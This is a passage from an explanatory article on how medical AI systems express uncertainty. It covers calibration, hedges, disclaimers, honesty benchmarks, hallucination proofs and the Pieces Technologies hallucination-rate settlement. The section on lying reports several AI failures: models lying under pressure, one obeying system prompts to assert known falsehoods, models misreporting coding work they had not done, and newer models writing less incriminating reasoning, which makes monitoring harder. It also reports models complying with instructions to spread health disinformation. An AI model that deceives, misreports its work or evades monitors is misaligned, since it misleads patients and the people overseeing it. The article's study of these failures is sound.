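| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | About ten answers | Yes |
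| Recalibration | A confidence score and 100 to 200 marked answers | Almost none | Yes |
| Conformal prediction | Marked answers and a list of options | 20 answers in Testoni and Calixto's version | Yes |
| Training with a scoring rule | Marked answers and the means to retrain the model | None after training | Not without the developer's help |

Access to log probabilities varies between companies and over time. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because neither supplied log probabilities in 2024, when OpenAI's models did. Testoni and Calixto report that log probabilities and reasoning text were unavailable for the three OpenAI models they tested. These limits apply to software developers who pay for direct access. A patient using an ordinary chatbot sees no probabilities, and can only ask how sure the model is or ask the same question again in a new conversation.

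A closed model's recalibration curve may no longer fit if the developer changes the model without changing its name, as OpenAI did several times with GPT-4o. The clinic will not find out until someone marks a new batch of answers.

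## Do people decide better when the uncertainty is shown to them?

An estimate of a model's uncertainty helps patients and doctors only if it leads them to better decisions. To test whether it does, researchers measure trust, reliance or correctness. Trust is what people think of the system and whether they want to use it, and reliance is whether they act on its answers. Correctness is whether the final decision is right, which matters most to the patient.

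*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, points out that clinicians' reliance on a tool may change even when their reported confidence does not. Lower reliance improves decisions when the model is wrong and worsens them when it is right, so a study that finds only that people trusted hedged answers less has not shown that they decided better.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

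An early experiment measured all three outcomes. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI system. The other three saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

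One group saw the answers without hedges. Another saw half of them with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the last group saw half with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
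|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system and less likely to agree with it, but raised their accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically non-significant effects on agreement and accuracy.

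People with no AI system had the highest accuracy of all, mainly because the system was wrong half the time. The last two rows of the table allow a rough estimate for better systems. If a system is right with probability *x*, people who see its unhedged answers match the accuracy of people without it when

$$88.5x+33.0(1-x)=77.9x+64.7(1-x)$$

This gives *x* ≈ 0.75, so an unhedged system would have to be right more than about 75% of the time to be worth consulting. With first-person hedges, the figure falls to about 58%. The estimate assumes that people would treat a more accurate system the same way, although they would probably come to rely on it more.

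The hedges were placed at random, so they must have helped in some way other than marking wrong answers. In the first-person group, people got 75.7% of questions right when the answer was hedged and 73.6% when it was not. The group that saw no hedges got only 63.9% right, which suggests that the hedges made people more careful in general. This caution could fade as people get used to the wording. A hedge that appeared mostly on wrong answers should work better, but this experiment did not test one.

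### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can tell from a model's text whether its answer is right (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions came from general exams and trivia quizzes, not from a medical test.

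The models' confidence, computed from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right. People who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would overestimate the models on this set.

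Longer explanations made participants more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". If this carries over to medicine, a paragraph of pharmacology could make a wrong dose more convincing.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, they kept only the responses to explanations in which the two matched. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

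This is probably because participants had no better source of answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, so when they doubted the model, they could find a better answer.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose a model flags a share *f* of its answers as doubtful, and readers respond to a share *u* of these flags by using another source. If the flagged answers are right with probability *p* and the other source with probability *s*, the share of correct decisions changes by

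$$f\,u\,(s-p)$$

Model B from the first section got 80 of 100 answers right, and its 40 low-confidence answers were right 57.5% of the time. If a clinician replaces half of those 40 using a reference that is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.575) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. If a layperson sees the same confidence labels but replaces half of the 40 with guesses that are right 35% of the time, accuracy falls by 4.5 points.

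Showing people a model's confidence can also make them overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment, not specific to medicine, in which participants could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their overconfidence rose by 7.0 percentage points when they saw only the model's answer and by 14.1 points when they also saw its confidence, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

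### Clinicians given right and wrong advice

Doctors can check a model's answer against their own knowledge, but that does not ensure that they use the answer well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which the median diagnostic score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that AI help did improve diagnosis in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, but that doctors and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

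These averages combine two kinds of mistake, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered exam questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

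*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* used the same two measures in an online experiment with dermatologists. A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both.

| | Chanda and colleagues | *Psychological Factors* |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 64.3% | 10.0% |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 64.6% | 85.6% |

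The tasks and systems differed, so the table can't show why one group of doctors was so much more receptive, but it does show that a general warning would not suit both. It might have protected some correct answers in Chanda and colleagues' study, but the dermatologists in the other experiment already ignored nine out of ten useful corrections and needed a reliable sign of when the advice was right.

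Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study used citations as that kind of sign. When the advice was correct and the physician's first answer was wrong, 76.9% switched if they judged that a source supported the advice, compared with 34.0% if they did not. When the advice was wrong and the physician had been right, eight out of 23 kept their answer if a source seemed to support the advice, compared with 23 out of 25 if none did.

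These last groups are small, and the physicians decided which sources were supportive. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. Trusting answers with supporting sources was also reasonable on average. In a subset of 192 questions, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source, and 65.8% otherwise. Supporting sources could still mislead a doctor when the answer was wrong.

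Studies of other kinds of tool also found that wrong advice does harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review adds that a language model's confident wording might increase this effect, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

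Explanations do not reliably protect clinicians from biased recommendations. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to do so. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased answer, although the estimates were very imprecise.

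Advice can also change how sure clinicians feel without making them more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a diagnostic aid were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy. A general practice trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described "a false sense of security" when a model came up with the same idea as the trainee.

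None of these results isolates the effect of a confidence figure on a doctor's decision. To measure that, researchers would have to give clinicians the same right and wrong answers from a language model, with and without a well-calibrated figure, and count how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

### When the conversation fails

Patients often have trouble before they have an answer to judge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own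 knowledge.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than these participants, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time and did not differ significantly from the control group.

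In the transcripts, the model mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer.

Better calibration could help with the second of these losses. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct, so a patient might choose better if the likelier conditions had higher probabilities attached. But probabilities can't help when the model never mentions the correct condition. In those conversations, the model needed to ask about the missing symptoms.

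Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Asking the model several times might have exposed this inconsistency, but each participant saw only one reply.

The models are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing them on simulated patients would not be enough to establish this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated users identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. The same caution applies to methods such as MedConf, whose tests included simulated patients.

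### Why a fixed disclaimer says nothing about a particular answer

A disclaimer is the simplest warning a developer can add, but many models no longer give one. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions based on common web searches. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional and that its reply should not replace professional advice. These appeared in 26.3% of replies from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

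The decline is probably real, but the yearly figures are not directly comparable. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and rates varied widely between models within a year. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. The researchers did not count simple advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They accessed the models through APIs, so they would not have seen a permanent notice on a chatbot's web page. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

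Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the question. The first half of this recommendation would not help a reader find the errors. Write *D* for the presence of a disclaimer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer with a disclaimer is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(D\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})+P(D\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}$$

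If every answer has a disclaimer, *P*(*D* | wrong) and *P*(*D* | right) are both 1, and the formula reduces to *P*(wrong). A reader who knows that 10% of answers are wrong will still put the chance of an error at 10% after reading the disclaimer.

Suppose the model adds a warning only when its confidence is low, and warnings appear on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 10 out of 100 answers are wrong, 15 carry a warning, and six of those are wrong. Of the other 85, four are wrong. The chance of an error is then 40% with a warning and about 5% without one, so readers can use the warnings to decide which answers to check.

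A fixed disclaimer can still correct someone who believes a doctor has checked the answers, and it may encourage general caution, as the random hedges did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It is less clear how long that caution lasts. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of health chatbots but showed them to participants only once. It measured how confident people felt about knowing when to rely on a chatbot, not whether they relied on it at the right times.

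### Numbers, phrases, highlights and referrals

A warning about a particular answer can take several forms. The examples in the table concern a question about a medicine.

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "70% likely to be right" | A wrong number looks exact |
| Phrase | "I'm fairly sure about this dose" | Readers understand it differently |
| Highlighted claim | The dose is marked as doubtful | Too many marks hide the important one |
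| Referral | "Check this dose with a pharmacist" | It may send people to the wrong place |

Numbers are the most precise way to show uncertainty. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), research on earlier AI systems found that percentages can improve people's performance and help them judge when to trust a system, although people can find them hard to interpret and act on. The larger risk is that the number overstates how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a pharmacist is 80% sure of a dose, and a model gives a different one with 99% confidence. If the model's answers at that level are right only 60% of the time, the number may persuade the pharmacist to give up the answer that is more likely to be right.

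Phrases are easier to read, but small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm quite sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact figures are uncertain. A developer who wants a phrase to mean 70% would have to test how users understand it.

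Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, recommends first-person hedges and cites Kim and colleagues. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that", although Kim and colleagues' experiment did not test percentages. The guide warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises testing them with real users.

Readers may also ignore a hedge. In Kim and colleagues' study, when a wrong answer began with a first-person hedge, participants still got the question wrong about 48% of the time, compared with 67% in the group that saw no hedges and 35% among people with no AI system.

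Highlighting suits long answers because it ties the warning to a particular claim. *U-Lens* (2026) describes the reader's task as finding the uncertain part, evaluating it and deciding how to respond. Designers can mark individual words, reasoning steps or the whole response, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) set out to compare these options.

The marks have to be selective because each extra one makes the others less useful, though a cautious developer may be tempted to mark everything that could be wrong. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, one of them wrong, and a doctor has time to check two. If the system highlights the wrong claim and one other, the doctor will find the error. If it highlights eight, including the wrong one, and the doctor checks two of those at random, the chance of finding the error is only 25%.

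A referral is the best format for patients who can't check an answer themselves, because it gives them a next step. That step should be easy to take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. Naming a pharmacist or a phone line that is open now should therefore work better than general advice to seek help.

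The model still has to judge how urgent the problem is, and the models Bean and colleagues tested were much worse at this than at naming conditions. Even when given the full scenario, they chose the right course of action only 49% to 65% of the time. In one conversation, a model told a participant in the UK to call an incomplete American phone number and then "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number.

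## Is there evidence that a system can never lie?

If a medical system never gave a false answer, nobody would need a confidence figure or a warning. At least one company has made nearly that claim in advertising a product. "It never lies" can mean that the system never asserts what it takes to be false, that it never asserts anything false, or that it invents facts too rarely to matter. No number of good answers can prove that a system never does something, though one counterexample can refute it. A claim about a rate is easier to support, because a large enough sample can show that the rate is probably below some figure.

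### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark compares what a model states under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Ren and colleagues list results for ten leading models, and none came close to perfect honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of about 1,500 scenarios. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%.

A model can avoid lying without telling the truth. The MASK honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so an evasive reply counts as much as an honest one. No model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of scenarios, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was evasive or had no stable belief in at least 27%. MASK also does not count lies of omission, such as leaving the main side effect out of a leaflet written for a drug company.

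Newer models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the April 2026 system card, the developer's report on its tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. That model scored 95.4% for honesty on MASK, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic used the original formula, the best of the three still lied in about one scenario in 22. Patients would probably encounter lies far less often, because the scenarios are designed to provoke them, but the result shows that even the highest-scoring model can lie.

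Later models are not always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The pressure often comes from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes when it builds a model into a product. Mythos 5.1 more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false, if it judges them to be low in harm. Harm is difficult to judge in medicine. For example, "This herbal tea is safe with any medicine" may look harmless, but a tea that contains St John's wort can make contraceptive pills less effective.

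Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. A model can evidently become more reliable on facts without getting better at resisting harmful instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of deception. The first used coding tasks that OpenAI chose as likely to lead a model to report work or checks it had not done. In the second, OpenAI gave models a task that normally needs a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final reply failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work about four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the missing search tool about ten times as often. The same fault could affect a patient who asks whether a manufacturer has recalled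 a medicine this week, if the model answers as though it had searched.

A rate ten times lower is still not zero. OpenAI observed no failures by Astra in a few other tests, such as one that planted an opportunity to cheat. It warns that these results do not establish reliability in other settings, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

Reading a model's written reasoning might catch lies that such tests miss, but both developers report that this check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Anthropic considers similar results for Mythos 5.1 weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

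Someone may also want a chatbot to mislead patients. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models instructed to give health disinformation, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta complied every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in eight of 20 answers. Whether these answers were lies depends on what the models would have said if asked neutrally. They would probably have rejected familiar false claims, such as that HIV is airborne.

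One of the researchers argues in a University of South Australia press release (2025) that the partial resistance proves effective safeguards are technically achievable. The result shows that models differ, but eight failures out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 19% to 64%, which is far from an effective safeguard. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may resist better.

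Published rules on honesty describe the developers' aims. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in Claude's constitution, and OpenAI teaches its models the principles in its Model Spec. Mythos 5.1 had this kind of training and still made claims it knew to be false.

A model's own assurance that it cannot lie is even weaker evidence, because the model generates it in the same way as any other answer. If training leads both honest and dishonest models to give this assurance, it does not help distinguish them. Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and then asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been true. Its replies disagreed with the benchmark's assessment in about one in six cases. The benchmark may be wrong in some of those cases, but a user cannot tell which.

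### Are false answers inevitable?

An honest system can still be wrong, so never saying anything false is a stricter standard than never lying. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no language model can meet the stricter standard. They define a hallucination as a difference between a model's output and a "ground truth" function, which gives the right output for every input. Both the model and the function must be computable, meaning that a program could produce their outputs. Because models cannot learn every computable function, Xu and colleagues conclude that a model used as a general problem solver will inevitably hallucinate.

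Proofs of this kind rest on what mathematicians call a diagonal argument. Suppose three models answer three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Constructed truth | No | No | Yes |

The last row reverses Model 1's answer to question 1, Model 2's answer to question 2 and Model 3's answer to question 3, so every model is wrong at least once. The construction also works for an endless list of models, provided a program can generate the list.

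The truth in the last row is constructed to contradict the models. The argument shows that no model can be right in every mathematically possible world, but a clinician needs a model that is right in the real one, where sotorasib targets G12C. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real world, so the result applies there too. That is fair for some computing problems, but the diagonal argument does not identify any clinical question that a model must get wrong.

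Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, discuss a more concrete proof by Banerjee and colleagues. It uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve this in every case, so a model that always answers such questions must sometimes be wrong, though few patients will ask them.

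Suzuki and colleagues accept that errors are inevitable in this sense but deny that their inevitability explains the practical problems of language models. A model can have infinitely many questions it would answer wrongly and still rarely make an error. Suppose all possible questions are numbered from most to least common, and people ask question *k* with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If a model answers the first 20 correctly and all the others wrongly, the chance that it answers a user's question wrongly is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

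Real medical questions are spread much more widely than this. A patient may have a combination of illnesses and medicines that no earlier user has asked about, and a base model is likely to make errors on facts that appear only once in its training data. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable in an open world, where new situations keep arising. A question about a drug approved last week is a medical example.

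Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes from Xu and colleagues' proof that a model needs retrieved documents and human reviewers, because it cannot eliminate hallucination by internal methods such as step-by-step reasoning. This is sensible advice, but the proof is a poor reason for preferring retrieval. A model with a search tool is still a computer program, so the same argument applies to it.

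Although their theorem sets a minimum error rate for base models, Kalai and colleagues write on OpenAI's website that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". They accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable.

The disagreement is largely about definitions. Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as an output that differs from the true answer, which, read literally, includes "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, which excludes abstentions. A program that stored 500 checked doses and replied "I don't know" to everything else would hallucinate almost all the time under the first definition but never under the second, provided the stored doses were right.

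Some readers have missed this difference. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the paper by Kalai and colleagues but tells students that hallucinations are inevitable. In a December 2025 talk, Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, limited the claim to pretrained models.

Abstention can eliminate a model's guesses, but not the false facts it has firmly learned. Developers may also choose not to make a model abstain more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without a search tool. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same. A hospital that wanted as few false statements as possible might therefore do better with Mythos 5.

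### Products that only return approved text

A developer can prevent a system from inventing text by not letting it write. A retrieval-only product searches a library of expert-approved text for the passage closest to the user's question and displays that passage word for word. Software can compare each output with the library and block anything that differs. This design can therefore guarantee that the product never invents text, without anyone having to sample its answers.

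The guarantee no longer holds if a language model rewrites or summarises the passage before the user sees it, as happens in many systems that search documents. Such a system can link to a real guideline and still give a dose that is not in it.

An exact quotation can still be a bad answer. Experts may have approved a recommendation that later turns out to be wrong, or nobody may have removed it after a new trial made it outdated. The search can also return a correct passage that does not fit the question. For example, a parent who asks about a child's dose may get the adult dose, which is accurate but could lead to an overdose. The display may also cut off part of a passage, such as the sentence about patients with kidney disease.

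False premises can also mislead users here. A library of sound medical text contains nothing on bixonimania, an eye disease that researchers made up. The closest passage might be about tired eyes and screens, and a user could easily take it as confirmation that the disease exists.

A made-up example shows how large these errors can be. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions and the library covers 700 of them. The search finds a passage that fits in 95% of those cases, and 99% of the passages are correct and up to date. About 658 of the answers are then good, and 42 are wrong or unsuitable. The product should decline the other 300 questions, but suppose it shows the nearest passage for 30 of them. Then 72 of the 730 displayed passages, or about 10%, mislead the user, although none of them is fabricated.

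Requiring a closer match before showing a passage would reduce these errors, but it would leave more questions unanswered. A buyer should therefore ask how often the product returns a passage that correctly answers the question and how often it returns nothing.

### How many checks a tiny error rate requires

A vendor might concede that its system can fabricate but claim that this almost never happens. The "rule of three" shows how much checking such a claim needs. Suppose a system fabricates something in each output with an unknown probability *p*, and reviewers check *n* independent outputs without finding a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

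$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Outputs checked without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A hundred answers without a fabrication are still compatible with a fabrication rate as high as 1 in 33. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, reviewers must check about 300,000 outputs and find no failures. At five minutes each, that takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. If they find one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of outputs checked, and they need roughly 474,000 outputs to support the same claim.

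The rule holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*), so reviewers who miss half the fabrications need 600,000 outputs instead of 300,000 to reach the same bound. The outputs must also represent ordinary use and be independent of each other. Answers to rewordings of one question are not independent.

The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but 4.2% is 4,200 times as high as 1 in 100,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair if the figures come from a difficult test. OpenAI's system card includes such a test, which uses conversations where users had flagged factual errors, and OpenAI warns against reading its results as everyday rates.

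### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, did advertise a rate of this size. It sells tools that summarise hospital patients' charts and draft progress notes. The tools do not answer clinical questions, but their marketing raises the same issue of proof. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* quotes a "severe hallucination rate" of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", which are the same number. Healthcare Dive gives the first as the rate of "critical" hallucinations and the second as the rate of "severe" ones. A hospital could not have judged either figure without definitions of "critical" and "severe".

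Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, alleged under the state's deceptive trade practices law that the metrics were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. At least four hospitals used the products. In late August 2024, the state asked a district court to approve a settlement (Holland & Knight, 2024). The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced it on 18 September.

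According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), Pieces paid nothing. For five years, whenever the company advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must either explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

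Pieces Technologies told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresents the agreement. Pieces says the agreement does not mention the safety of its products or offer evidence of a risk to the public, and that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations in clinical summaries.

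Neither a settlement without an admission nor the company's confidence establishes whether the advertised rate was true. In the method Pieces described to Healthcare Dive, a second AI system compares randomly selected summaries with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries.

This makes it practical to screen many summaries, but the physician never sees a hallucination that the second system misses. If that system catches only half of the severe hallucinations, the measured rate will be at most half the true rate, however many summaries it screens. To estimate how many it misses, physicians would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged summaries. Even then, supporting the advertised figure would take the equivalent of about 300,000 fully checked summaries without a severe hallucination.

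Checking an answer to a clinical question is harder than checking a summary, which reviewers can compare with the patient's chart, because they may first have to establish the correct answer.

### A claim that evidence could support

A vendor of a system that answers questions about doses could defend a more modest claim. With invented numbers, it might read as follows:

> We randomly sampled 3,000 questions that hospital pharmacists asked version 4.2 in May. Two pharmacists independently checked every dose in the answers against the national formulary. Four answers (0.13%; 95% interval 0.04% to 0.34%) gave a dose that the formulary does not support. The system declined to answer 12% of the questions.

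The claim covers only pharmacists' questions about doses, not questions from parents or about rare diseases. A vendor that wanted to include those would have to sample them too and report the results separately, so that good results on easy questions did not hide failures on difficult ones.

It also defines an error in a way another pharmacist could apply. Without that definition, the figure of 0.13% would mean little, as the orthodontic study's very different rates for the same answers showed. A benchmark score can't replace this count. OpenAI reports a score of 64.7 for Astra on HealthBench Professional, which tests the kinds of tasks clinicians use models for, but the score comes from a marking scheme and an adjustment for length, so it can't be converted into a share of answers with invented facts.

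From the interval, a buyer can see that the true rate could be more than twice the measured one, even if the pharmacists made no mistakes. The share of declined questions shows whether the vendor got the low rate by answering only the easy ones. The description of the method lets others find faults, and even careful developers need that check. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results, published less than three weeks earlier, because it had misconfigured the tests.

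The claim is valid only while the product uses the same model version. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. If the vendor switches its product from one model to the next, its pharmacists have to check a new sample.
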